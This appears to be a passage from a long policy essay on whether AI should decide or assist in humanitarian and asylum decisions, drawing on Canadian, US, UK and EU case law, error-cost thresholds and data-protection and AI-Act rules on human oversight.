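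Section 25(1) of Canada's immigration statute allows the minister to exempt people from the ordinary requirements, and so let them stay, if "humanitarian and compassionate considerations" justify it. In 1967, Parliament gave a new Immigration Appeal Board a similar power to halt deportations on such grounds. A government spokesman explained at the time that the rules were necessarily general and could not fit everyone's circumstances.

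The Board first defined the phrase in *Chirwa* (1970). Its chair, Janet Scott, started from a dictionary definition of compassion. She held that the phrase covered facts, established by evidence, that would excite in a reasonable person in a civilised community "a desire to relieve the misfortunes of another". The misfortunes had to be serious enough to warrant special relief. She conceded that the definition was partly subjective and warned against applying it so widely that it destroyed the ordinary immigration rules.

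The Supreme Court of Canada's *Kanthasamy v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2015) shows how officials can lose sight of that purpose. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil from northern Sri Lanka, was sixteen in 2010 when the army and then the police detained and questioned him. His family sent him to an uncle in Canada. After Canadian authorities rejected his refugee claim, he applied to stay on compassionate grounds, and his application arrived the day before he turned eighteen. A psychologist diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder, adjustment disorder and depression, and thought deportation would probably make his condition worse.

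The officer followed ministerial guidelines, which told her to look for hardship that was "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate". She considered his circumstances one by one and found that none met that standard. For example, she accepted the diagnosis but faulted him for not showing that he had sought treatment in Canada or could not get it in Sri Lanka. The Supreme Court set her decision aside by five votes to two. The majority held that the guidelines' adjectives described hardship and did not set separate legal tests, and that she should have weighed his youth, his illness and the likely discrimination together. It also held that the harm removal would do to his mental health counted whether or not treatment was available in Sri Lanka.

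The two dissenting judges thought the majority's approach was too vague and might let officers decide cases on sympathy. They proposed asking whether decent, fair-minded Canadians would find a refusal "simply unacceptable". A case would have to be strong enough to produce a broad consensus.

### Applying the test or predicting the answer

In several rulings before 2015, the Federal Court treated the guidelines' wording as the legal test. A system trained on officers' decisions from those years could therefore learn to refuse applicants like Kanthasamy for reasons the Supreme Court later held unreasonable. It might predict officers' decisions almost perfectly and still recommend unlawful ones.

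Developers could instead try to predict how the public would react, perhaps by showing the file to a thousand Canadians and counting how many wanted to help. The dissenting judges' references to consensus seem to suggest this approach, but a survey cannot establish who counts as reasonable, decent or fair-minded. If 70% of respondents wanted to deport the boy because they disliked Tamils, an officer could not conclude from this that his misfortunes deserved no relief.

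A large language model could come closer to applying the test. Given the file and the court's judgment, it could weigh the boy's age, illness and prospects together and explain why they did or did not warrant relief. It might avoid the officer's mistakes more reliably than a tired human would. The court criticised her for reasoning piecemeal and too literally, not for lacking pity, and *Chirwa* does not require an official to feel it. An official can work out what would move a reasonable person without being moved, just as a judge can decide what would frighten a reasonable person without being afraid.

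Other parts of Canadian law sound more demanding. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court said that officers must be "alert, alive and sensitive" to children's interests. But judges reviewing a decision rely mostly on the officer's written reasons. A language model can write sensitive prose, so they may not be able to tell from the reasons whether anyone was sensitive to the child.

A better objection is that people should set the standard for relief. When an officer decides that a new kind of misfortune warrants relief, her decision and the court's response to it help settle what a reasonable person in Canada should find intolerable, rather than just reporting what the community already thinks. A model's answer would be based on what people have written in the past. If officials accepted its answers in thousands of files, its leanings would become the national standard of compassion without anyone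 having chosen them. Publishing the model's instructions and having judges review its decisions would reduce this risk, but then people would again be setting the standard.

### Whether anyone can have a right to mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) go further in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. If it means an outcome milder than the rules require, a program can deliver it. If it means that someone with the power to enforce a rule chooses not to, out of fellow feeling, then a system without feelings cannot show mercy. A man allowed to stay with his family has little reason to care which kind he received. The difference matters more to a man who must leave, because if a person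 decided his case, he can at least know that someone considered sparing him.

Huq objects that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. *Kanthasamy* suggests that people can still have a right to be properly considered for mercy. Nobody in Canada has a right to compassionate relief, but an applicant inside the country can require the minister to consider the request, and a court can set aside a refusal if the officer considered the request badly. It remains disputed whether proper consideration has to come from a person.

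Huq thinks the state can sensibly use machine learning where it makes many similar decisions that depend on prediction and has plenty of past data. Writing in 2020, he excluded ethical questions, including those about "belonging". A request to stay on compassionate grounds largely raises questions of this kind. The boundary has become less clear since then, because language models produce arguments about ethical questions, and Huq himself added a "yet?" to his claim that machines cannot resolve them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reach a similar limit for different reasons. They criticise the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly, since it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about human beings.

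### Kind words from a machine

Recent experiments suggest that a machine's words need not sound cold. In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues published four experiments with 556 participants, who read replies to people describing emotional experiences. On average, participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than the human ones, including those from trained crisis responders, even when they knew whether a person or an AI had written each reply.

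In nine studies published the same year, Matan Rubin and colleagues told some of their 6,282 participants that replies written by an AI system came from a person. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed this. They seem to value human attention separately from the quality of the words.

Neither result shows that an AI system would decide an immigration case compassionately. The replies offered comfort, and whoever wrote them had no power over the recipients. In *Chirwa*, compassion is a desire to relieve someone's misfortune, and the official can act on it by letting the person stay. A language model could write Kanthasamy a refusal letter that readers rated as warmer than the officer's, and he would still have to leave the country. The participants in Ovsyannikova's experiments were also bystanders judging how a reply would sound to someone else. A ministry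 that took such ratings as proof of compassion could improve its score by rewriting its letters while refusing just as many people.

### Bearing the weight of a refusal

Many people feel that nobody should put another person at risk of torture or death without knowing that they are doing it, and that anyone refused protection should be able to point to someone who is answerable. An official who has to sign the refusal may reread the file the night before. If she was wrong, she can regret it, explain herself and press for the case to be reopened. When software makes the decision, its supplier can correct an error and pay compensation, but nobody who works there decided to send that particular person back.

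Government departments already divide responsibility among so many people that no one may end up holding it. One official conducts the interview, another writes the refusal, a third arranges the flight, and each can blame the policy. The burden of refusing people may also do harm, since a caseworker who does it every day may protect herself by ceasing to believe applicants. Huq notes that people also shape a machine's decisions when they choose its data and what it should predict. He thinks the dispute is about when people should be involved, not whether they are.

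On that account, a minister could take responsibility for the whole system before it decides anything, and would be answerable for its error rate and for the choice to use it. But approving a system that will wrongly refuse about five refugees in every hundred is different from refusing one of them, because the minister never has to consider why a particular woman, with her own history, should go. Defenders of human decisions can fairly insist on that difference, but they should also accept that the same objection applies to an official who signs fifty refusals in an afternoon.

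Granting protection does not raise the same problem. The practice of recognising whole groups at once suggests that nobody needs to take personal responsibility for each decision to protect someone. The argument from responsibility therefore supports only a right to have a person make any decision to refuse protection, which is narrower than the right its defenders often claim. It would allow a machine to grant protection by itself.

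### The price of a human decision

Huq considers a similarly one-sided arrangement, in which people can appeal to a human only when the machine's decision goes against them. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check mistakenly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but warns against designing a system around them. People he calls the Elizabeth Taylors will also appeal. The machine correctly rejected them, but they may persuade a reviewer to reverse the decision. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the case.

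He adds that human review often makes results less accurate. Studies found that when probation officers overrode a statistical assessment of reoffending risk, its predictions became worse overall. Huq sees a parallel in American sentencing, where the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005. The guidelines worked like a simple algorithm, and once judges had more freedom to depart from them, differences between judges grew sharply. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" and have the law improve the machines.

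These findings apply only partly to asylum. Researchers can check a forecast of reoffending against what the offender did, but they can seldom check whether a refusal of asylum was correct. A count of total errors also gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful grant. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 people, of whom 50 are refugees. Human reviewers look at every refusal and grant protection to 30 of the 50 refugees, but they also wrongly grant it to 60 of the other 950 people. Wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 20, but total errors rise from 50 to 80, so the review fails on Huq's measure. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful grant should still want the review.

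If the reviewers saved only five refugees from wrongful refusal and made the same 60 wrongful grants, a wrongful refusal would have to be more than twelve times as bad as a wrongful grant for the review to do more good than harm. People who believe that a state owes claimants a human decision may want the review even if it fails that test, but they should say how much accuracy they would give up for it. They also have to count the burden that waiting puts on claimants, since caseworkers' time is limited and a refugee may spend two years in a hostel before one is free to hear her. Letting a machine grant the clearest claims would shorten her wait and give caseworkers more time for the people they might refuse.

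## The view that whoever decides most accurately should decide

Suppose that officials wrongly refuse ten in every hundred refugees and that a machine would wrongly refuse five. On the accuracy view, the person with most at stake is the refugee whom an official refuses but the machine would have recognised. Other people may find a human decision more respectful, but she may go to prison or die because the state preferred it.

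The argument is stronger if refugees choose before they know the outcome. Suppose a newly arrived woman has a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly refused by an official and a one-in-twenty chance with the machine. If she cares mainly about her safety, she will choose the machine, and so will every other refugee with the same odds. Anyone who would still send her case to an official has to explain why a human hearing justifies doubling her risk of wrongful refusal.

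Suppose that, deciding the same claims, officials would wrongly refuse ten refugees and a machine would wrongly refuse five. If there are only two refugees whom both would refuse, switching to the machine saves eight and sends back three whom an official would have recognised. The switch is still worthwhile if the mistakes fall at random. But if they fall mostly on speakers of one dialect, those speakers may face a higher risk after the switch, and they would not have chosen it. Supporters of the view therefore need error rates for each group of claimants as well as an average.

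Two academic proposals apply this concern with accuracy to AI, though both leave the final decision to a person.

### Making officials less sure

Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, start from the problem that officials often feel certain on thin evidence and seldom learn whether they were right. A well-built statistical model gives its best estimate and a measure of how far wrong that estimate could be. They expect this measure to be large for asylum claims because good data are scarce. An official about to refuse someone would then see how little the evidence supports any firm conclusion.

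They compare this with a weather forecast. Whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 70% chance of rain depends on how much the walker minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying the umbrella. If the forecaster rounds the figure up and announces rain, some people will take umbrellas who would have gone without if they had known about the 30% chance of staying dry. An asylum official likewise needs both a forecast and a view about which mistake is worse.

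Showing officials their uncertainty helps claimants only if the law resolves doubt in claimants' favour, and Evans Cameron and colleagues think that most countries' law does the opposite. In Canada, a claimant has to show only "more than a mere possibility" of persecution, but she must first prove each fact to be more likely than not. Suppose an official accepts that a woman's former husband wants to kill her and could find her, but there is hardly any evidence about whether the police would protect her. She loses, because the burden of proof is hers. A tool that made the official less sure about the police would make that result more likely, and they concede that under present law it "would only hurt claimants".

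England's Court of Appeal rejected this two-step method in *Karanakaran* because it discards doubts that should still count in the final decision. In *The failures of a 'model' system*, published in Forced Migration Review, Evans Cameron compares using the method to eating a wild mushroom because the mushroom is probably a chanterelle.

Her own rule, that the claimant's explanation stands unless another is decisively stronger, would reverse the result. The woman would win if the official were equally unsure whether the police would protect her. Doubts about the police would count in her favour, so a tool that exposed them would help her.

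Most of the benefit in this proposal comes from the change in the law, which a parliament could make without buying any software. The software adds something only if it can tell doubtful cases from clear ones. If it reported great uncertainty about every file, a general written warning could do the same job. The paper does not report building or testing a tool, and it identifies the display of uncertainty as the biggest technical problem.

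The kind of AI also matters. Hertz and colleagues, writing in Verfassungsblog, point out that developers have generally built large language models in a way that means they may produce invented answers instead of indicating uncertainty. They suggest a use that does not depend on the model's confidence. Before an official decides, the software would give an explanation for each possible outcome, so that she has to consider why she might be wrong.

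### Taking fear out of the test

Kinchin and Mougouei (2022), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, want a different change in the law. Like Hathaway and Hicks, they object to refusing people in real danger because an official does not believe they are afraid. Officials often infer fear from conduct. Evans Cameron (2008), in *Risk Theory and 'Subjective Fear'*, identified three assumptions behind such inferences: that frightened people leave at once, ask for protection in the first safe country they reach, and never go back. Kinchin and Mougouei quote a decision that criticised an Iraqi man's "nonchalant attitude" in not finding out what happened after he left, and treated it as a reason to doubt his claim.

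Kinchin and Mougouei would define a well-founded fear solely as an objective risk. States already disregard individual fear when they recognise whole groups as refugees in an emergency. Officials could then use AI for tasks that Kinchin and Mougouei think it may do well, such as searching country information, spotting outdated or biased reports, and finding evidence that supports a claimant's account. They hope officials with better facts would investigate more and leave less for the claimant to prove.

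Kinchin and Mougouei warn that once software can check a story against records, officials may come to expect records, although a credible account does not normally need them. Stolen or shared data could also expose refugees to the governments they fled. Unlike an official, who can learn to question her own assumptions, a model trained on biased labels goes on applying the bias. Kinchin and Mougouei call it neither ethical nor feasible to have a machine choose between competing accounts of a claimant's fear.

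Another reservation is that a model's data describe the past, while a refugee claim concerns the future. This also counts against their own proposal, since removing fear from the test makes the question simpler to state without making the answer easier to predict.

### How sure an official should be

Suppose a model could estimate the probability that a claim is good, meaning that the claimant really is a refugee. Call this probability *p*. Give a wrongful grant a cost of 1 and a wrongful refusal a cost of *k*, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the official refuses, she is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pk*. If she grants, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Granting is better when

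1 − *p* < *pk*, or, rearranged, *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the official should grant whenever the claim is more likely to be good than not. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Counting each wrongful grant as one unit of harm, refusing a hundred claims that each have a 20% chance of being good would wrong about twenty refugees and do 180 units of harm, while granting them all would do 80. If each claim had only a 5% chance, refusing them all would do 45 units of harm and granting them all would do 95.

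The Eyeopener, a student newspaper in Toronto, quotes Evans Cameron's book as saying that it is better to grant status to ten people who do not need it than to deny it to one who does. That makes *k* at least ten and puts the threshold at about 9% or lower. In *Could artificial intelligence improve decision-making in refugee cases?* (2021), Evans Cameron calls a wrongful refusal worse "by orders of magnitude". If that means a hundred times worse, an official should grant any claim with more than about a 1% chance of being good.

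### The one-in-ten remark

The best-known number in refugee law, 10%, comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The claimant was a 38-year-old Nicaraguan woman who had overstayed a visit to the United States. Her brother had been imprisoned and tortured for his politics, and she expected the Nicaraguan authorities to interrogate and torture her because the two had fled together. An immigration judge rejected her asylum claim because she had not shown that persecution was more likely than not.

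The Supreme Court held that he had applied the wrong standard. Justice Stevens, for the majority, borrowed an example from the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, who imagined a country known to kill every tenth man or send him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped from it would plainly have a well-founded fear. Stevens added that a person with only "a 10% chance of being shot, tortured, or otherwise persecuted" could still have one. He endorsed a "reasonable possibility" standard and did not set 10% as the minimum.

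Stevens's 10% was the danger a person faces when the facts are known, whereas the 10% in the decision rule is how sure the official must be that the claimant meets the refugee definition. The two can lead to opposite results in the same case.

Suppose a man says that a militia has put him on a list, and the official thinks there is a 30% chance that this is true. If it is true, he has a 20% chance of persecution on return, and if it is false, he has practically none. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall risk of 6%, so an official who required a risk of at least one in ten would refuse him. But a man who really is on the list faces a 20% risk, which makes him a refugee. The chance that his claim is good is therefore 30%, and with *k* at 9 the official should grant it. A Canadian adjudicator who required each fact to be more likely than not would reject his claim about the list and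 so never assess the danger.

Conversely, an official may be 95% sure that a woman's story is true but think that the events she describes put her at only a 2% risk. If the law requires a risk of at least 10%, she does not qualify as a refugee, even though the official believes her. A single "risk score" would hide the difference between these cases, so an AI system should report the two probabilities separately.

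### Who sets the weight

A model can apply *k*, but no amount of data on past claims can determine what *k* should be. Such data might show how often returned people go to prison, or what it costs to house someone who did not need protection, but how many mistaken grants are worth accepting to spare one refugee from torture is a moral question. A language model will suggest a number if asked, but that number is one more opinion until a person with the authority to set the standard adopts it.

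A system applies some value of *k* even if its designers never choose one explicitly. If it is trained to copy past decisions, it copies the caution or generosity of the officials who made them. If its designers aim only for as few mistakes as possible, they have set *k* at 1. Given ten claimants who each have a 30% chance of being refugees, that system would refuse all ten, and on average three of those refusals would be wrong.

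The total number of mistakes is therefore an incomplete measure of accuracy for this view. As in the example of human reviewers checking a machine's refusals, an arrangement that makes fewer mistakes in total can be worse if it produces more wrongful refusals.

A single value of *k* may also be too crude. Refusing someone who would almost certainly be killed seems worse than refusing someone with a one-in-ten chance of a prison term, though both are refugees. Stratton (2019), writing about Australian courts, argues for a standard of proof that varies with the consequences, because a fixed standard cannot properly account for improbable but grave outcomes. An asylum system could do the same, but someone would have to choose several weights instead of one.

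In Canada, individual adjudicators now decide for themselves which mistake to prefer. Evans Cameron objects that the law allows this, and she argues that politicians can influence adjudicators by making one kind of harm more vivid than the other. Publishing *k* would at least let claimants' lawyers see the choice and challenge it.

### Consistency

Evans Cameron and colleagues describe a Canadian adjudicator who heard claims from two members of one family within hours of each other. Both relatives feared the same people for the same reasons and relied on the same evidence, but the adjudicator reached opposite conclusions. At least one decision was wrong, and a program with fixed settings could have given both the same answer.

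Smaller, incidental details of procedure matter too. Kinchin and Mougouei cite an American appeal in which the asylum form had room for about ten lines on the applicant's experiences. He gave more detail at his hearing, and the court warned against treating such a difference as a sign of lying. Kinchin and Mougouei suggest that automated interviews could put the same questions to everyone in the same conditions. In a 2018 criminal justice study, people recalled events better when they and the interviewer appeared as avatars than when they met face to face. The study did not involve asylum seekers, and a fixed list of questions would miss anything its author had not thought to ask about.

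Software is also easier to check for unequal treatment than an official is. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts wrote a program called Themis that changes one characteristic in a system's input and records how often the output changes. It could show whether an asylum model would reject a woman's claim but accept the same claim from a man. An official can't be tested this way, because they would remember the case when deciding it again.

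But consistent decisions can still be wrong. A program that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent. When officials differ, a refugee who meets a harsh one may find a better one on appeal. If the appeal body relies on the same model as the first decision, she could lose twice for the same reason. Making decisions consistent could also mean making the generous officials as harsh as the others.

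### Delay

A slow system harms people even when its decisions are right. Kinchin and Mougouei cite an August 2019 press report that asylum seekers in Britain were waiting more than six months for decisions, and they note that UNHCR has also had large backlogs. Deciding claims also involves a lot of reading. The Canadian refugee board's information on one country can exceed 7,000 pages, as Evans Cameron and colleagues report, and a person cannot absorb that much before a hearing.

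A comparison of human and machine decisions should count delay as well as accuracy. Suppose that human decisions take a year longer than a machine's but wrongly refuse five fewer refugees in every thousand claims. The thousand claimants together wait a thousand extra years, or two hundred for each refugee spared a wrongful refusal. Many people would still accept the delay, because a claimant can recover from a year in a hostel but perhaps not from the torture that a wrongful refusal could lead to. The delay would be harder to accept if the human decisions were no more accurate.

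This argument supports fast grants better than fast refusals. A refugee who gets protection in a week loses nothing by the speed, but one who is refused in a week may not have had time to find a lawyer, obtain a medical report or trust anyone enough to describe a rape. Governments can also shorten the queue by hiring more caseworkers, so the comparison should include what the money for the software would otherwise buy.

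### What the view needs

To show that a machine is more accurate, someone has to know which decisions were right. This is easier in medicine than in asylum cases. Evans Cameron and colleagues describe a test of a Babylon Health AI system that sorted patients by urgency. The system and a group of doctors assessed invented cases, for which a judge had set the range of acceptable answers. The system's advice was safe, meaning urgent enough, in 97% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors. It was appropriate slightly less often, at 90% against 90.5%. Reporting safety separately helps reveal the more dangerous mistake, which is sending a seriously ill patient away. Asylum researchers lack reliable outcomes for such a test, and a panel of experts who agreed on the answers might only share the same assumptions.

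The comparison must also be fair to both sides. Giving officials only a written file would remove their main advantage, the chance to question the claimant. Comparing the machine with an ideal examiner who has unlimited time would be equally misleading, since officials make many mistakes under ordinary pressure. A fair trial would test the present procedure, officials using the tool, and the tool alone. Researchers would count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately for each group of claimants, and would fix *k* before anyone saw the results.

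The last condition is that the state wants fewer wrongful refusals, and critics of border technology doubt that many states do. Evans Cameron and colleagues expect that a large fall in refusals could bring political pressure, more claimants and less public trust. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Transformation through collaboration* (2022), Evans Cameron saw "a very real chance" that international refugee protection would no longer exist in ten years. A government that adopted such a tool to protect refugees could later lower *k* from 9 to 1 in response to that pressure. The model's estimates would be as accurate as before, but officials would now refuse every claimant whose chance of being a refugee was between 10% and 50%.

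## The view that AI may assist if a person decides

Most governments and international bodies hold that software may transcribe, search, summarise and sort as long as a human official makes the decision. This offers speed and better evidence to people who care most about accuracy, and keeps a human decision-maker for people who think the state owes claimants one. However, it is unclear how much the official still decides once the software has prepared the file.

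### Official positions

The European Commission's *European Asylum and Migration Management Strategy* (2026) envisages AI tools in national asylum procedures within five years. The Commission suggests using them to interpret, translate and transcribe, to collect and analyse country information, to manage the flow of cases, and to check that applications are complete. A new Forum for AI on Migration is to plan how to introduce them. All these tasks come before the decision, though an analysis of country information can largely determine it. The Commission refers to the EU's AI Act for limits on the tools.

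UNHCR decides refugee status itself in some countries, so its policy covers its own decisions as well as its advice to states. In its *AI Approach*, UNHCR (2025) describes a planned tool that would identify where cases get stuck between interview and review, so that managers could, for example, send interpreters where there are too few. It says the tool is "not aimed at automating eligibility decisions". It also promises a "human-in-command approach", which usually means that people control whether and how to use a system. This is less specific than requiring a person to approve each output. In July 2026, UNHCR (2026) again called for "sustained human oversight", because AI systems produce false information and can reproduce biases in their training data.

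The most detailed rules apply to British immigration judges, who hear appeals against Home Office refusals. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that these judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. It can summarise the evidence, arrange events in a timeline, list the points in dispute and put them into a template for the written decision. Judges may not use it for analysis, and they alone are responsible for their rulings. They may, however, have it compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and arguments and point out omissions. This is hard to separate from analysis, because an omission matters only if the missing point was relevant.

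The judiciary has given two reasons for leaving analysis to humans. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) advises judges against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". A better chatbot would remove that reason. The second reason is a principle that would apply however good the tools became. *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) requires AI to "support but not replace" judicial decisions, and Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a further passage that forbids AI tools to "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". But Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice, has suggested that people might come to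 prefer machine justice because it would be quicker and cheaper.

### The case for assistance

Finding evidence often takes much longer than checking it. Suppose a man fears a militia, and an AI tool finds a report that police in his town released the men who threatened him. An official might have needed a day to find that report among thousands of pages, but she can check the passage in ten minutes. She can then spend her time deciding whether the report makes his fear well-founded.

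Sir Colin Birss, the judge who leads on AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. According to Legal Cheek, he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether the chatbot's version was acceptable. This is a good test of safe assistance. A judge can easily meet it when the chatbot writes a paragraph about familiar law, but not when it summarises a file she has not read.

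Backlogs make the case more urgent. Eastern Eye reported that 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting in Britain, nearly double the figure a year earlier. UNHCR holds about 25,000 status interviews a year, averaging three hours each, and estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 staff hours annually, or about an hour per interview. It also expects more accurate records and better rapport between interviewer and claimant. People who insist that claimants need human understanding have reason to welcome a tool that lets interviewers pay attention instead of typing. However, UNHCR lists several obstacles, including poor recordings, varied equipment and interviews in more than one language.

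Whether claimants benefit from the saved time depends on how managers use it. Hiroshi Miyauchi, a UNHCR officer who worked in Bangladesh, told UNHCR's website that generative AI had freed the hours his team needed "to sit with refugees". His team had used it to help draft a strategy, not to decide claims. A ministry with a long queue might instead raise each caseworker's target. Claimants would still benefit from faster decisions, but caseworkers would have no more time for each of them.

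Keeping a person in charge also makes someone accountable for the result. An official who relied on a faulty summary could not excuse herself by blaming the software, and knowing this gives her a reason to check the summary.

Caution is another reason to let AI assist while a person decides. Nobody has shown that a machine decides asylum claims more accurately than officials do. If a summarising tool proves unreliable, a ministry can withdraw it and caseworkers can go back to the transcripts. The ministry would find it harder to reverse a switch to automated decisions if it had meanwhile lost its experienced examiners.

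### European data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A refusal of asylum clearly has such an effect. One exception lets a state authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, which asylum files usually contain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, while keeping the main exceptions.

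The word "solely" seems to let a government avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA for information about the score, it replied that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could not have explained the score, and SCHUFA could have denied making any decision.

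The ruling could matter for Germany's dialect software. Suppose a man says he is Syrian, the software gives an 85% match with Gulf Arabic, and officials refuse nearly everyone with such a mismatch. His lawyer could argue that the percentage was in effect the decision. That argument would fail if officials often believed applicants despite a mismatch. The lawyer would therefore need figures on how officials respond to the software's results, and the asylum office may not have them.

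It is less clear whether *SCHUFA* covers a summary. A credit score suggests a yes or a no, but a summary may not suggest either, so an official can rely on it completely and still have to decide. The Court was ruling on a probability and had no reason to consider software that selects what an official reads.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes several uses of AI in migration and asylum as high-risk but allows them all under conditions. They include lie detectors, systems that assess the risk a person poses, and systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including "related assessments of the reliability of evidence". A member state could therefore buy a successor to iBorderCtrl, the project that searched travellers' faces for signs of lying, if national law and other EU law permitted it.

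One of these conditions is human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Authorities that use the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties require supervision of the system, but they do not set a general rule that a person must decide every asylum claim.

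Several of the Act's protections are weaker in this field. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Developers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the public cannot see the entries for asylum and border systems. A refugee's lawyer may therefore not be able to learn from the database that a system exists.

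A wider exemption could matter more, because it exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The Act's introductory text lists searching, indexing and text processing as examples of preparatory tasks. A supplier could argue that summarising an interview is also preparatory, while a claimant's lawyer could reply that the summary influences what the official believes. The European Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on which systems count as high-risk.

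The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Bhavya Johari describes a provisional deal in May 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and notes that it came only months after the Commission announced its Forum for AI on Migration. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July. For more than a year, authorities can therefore introduce asylum tools "in line with" the Act without being bound by its main safeguards for such tools. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring some older systems into compliance.

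### Britain and Canada

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an official who approves every output without looking should not count. But a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

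The British Act allows automated decisions more widely than the old rule did, provided people can learn about the decision, respond to it, have a human intervene and contest it. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health. An automated asylum refusal would usually use such data, so it would need either the claimant's explicit consent or, in practice, a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

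Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and revised in June 2025, bases its requirements more directly on what is at stake. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so calling a system an assistant does not exempt it. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels of impact. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, but a system may decide alone at the lower two. A wrongful refusal of asylum can be irreversible, so an honest assessment should place a system used to decide asylum claims at or near the top level. The directive is government policy, not a statute, and the Treasury Board can therefore change it without Parliament's approval.

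### What real human control requires

A ministry can make any of these arrangements look compliant by putting an official's name on each decision. In *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era* (2022), Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that human control protects people only if the official can reach a view informed, but not determined, by the AI's analysis. The official needs expertise, information from other sources, and the authority to reject the output in practice as well as in law. Many asylum offices are underfunded and train their staff poorly, and politicians may press them for particular results.

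The other conditions are of little use without enough time. If a transcript has fifty pages and an official reads a page every two minutes, she needs an hour and forty minutes to read it. A manager who gives her forty minutes for the whole file has in effect told her to rely on the summary, whatever the manual says about reading the evidence. She would have a real chance to follow the manual if managers measured how long the reading takes before setting the target.

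She also needs the original material. The guidance for judges requires them "always" to read the underlying documents, because AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". In asylum cases, the original material should include the recording of the interview. When the interpreter put the Iranian woman's arrest in the wrong year, every transcript and summary based on his words would have repeated the mistake, and only the recording would show what the woman said. Software could make checking quicker by linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage, but the links would not lead to passages the summary left out.

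An official has to know refugee law and the country concerned, and she should also know how the software tends to fail. If it often confuses two militias with similar names, she can look for that error, but she will learn about it only if somebody compares outputs with the originals and tells staff what they found. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that experts at Britain's Home Office checked just 0.3% of AI case summaries between April and July. A caseworker who has used summaries since her first day may also never have learned what to look for in a full transcript.

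A decision-maker's freedom to disagree with the software depends partly on paperwork. If she must write a page to justify rejecting its suggestion but can accept it with one click, she has a reason to accept it when she is unsure. A fairer procedure would ask her to record a provisional view before she sees the suggestion, and to explain her final decision whether or not she agrees with the software. Managers would also have to avoid treating frequent disagreement as a sign of poor work.

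Finally, the claimant must be able to appeal before the state removes her. *Automating Asylum* (2026) examines this requirement under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy, and concludes that AI may support administrative tasks only if claimants still receive an individual assessment that they can contest. To contest a summary, a claimant must know it exists and be able to read it. The lawyers whose opinion EIN reported say that the Home Office does not show claimants the output of its tools, and they understand that it does not tell claimants about the tools either.

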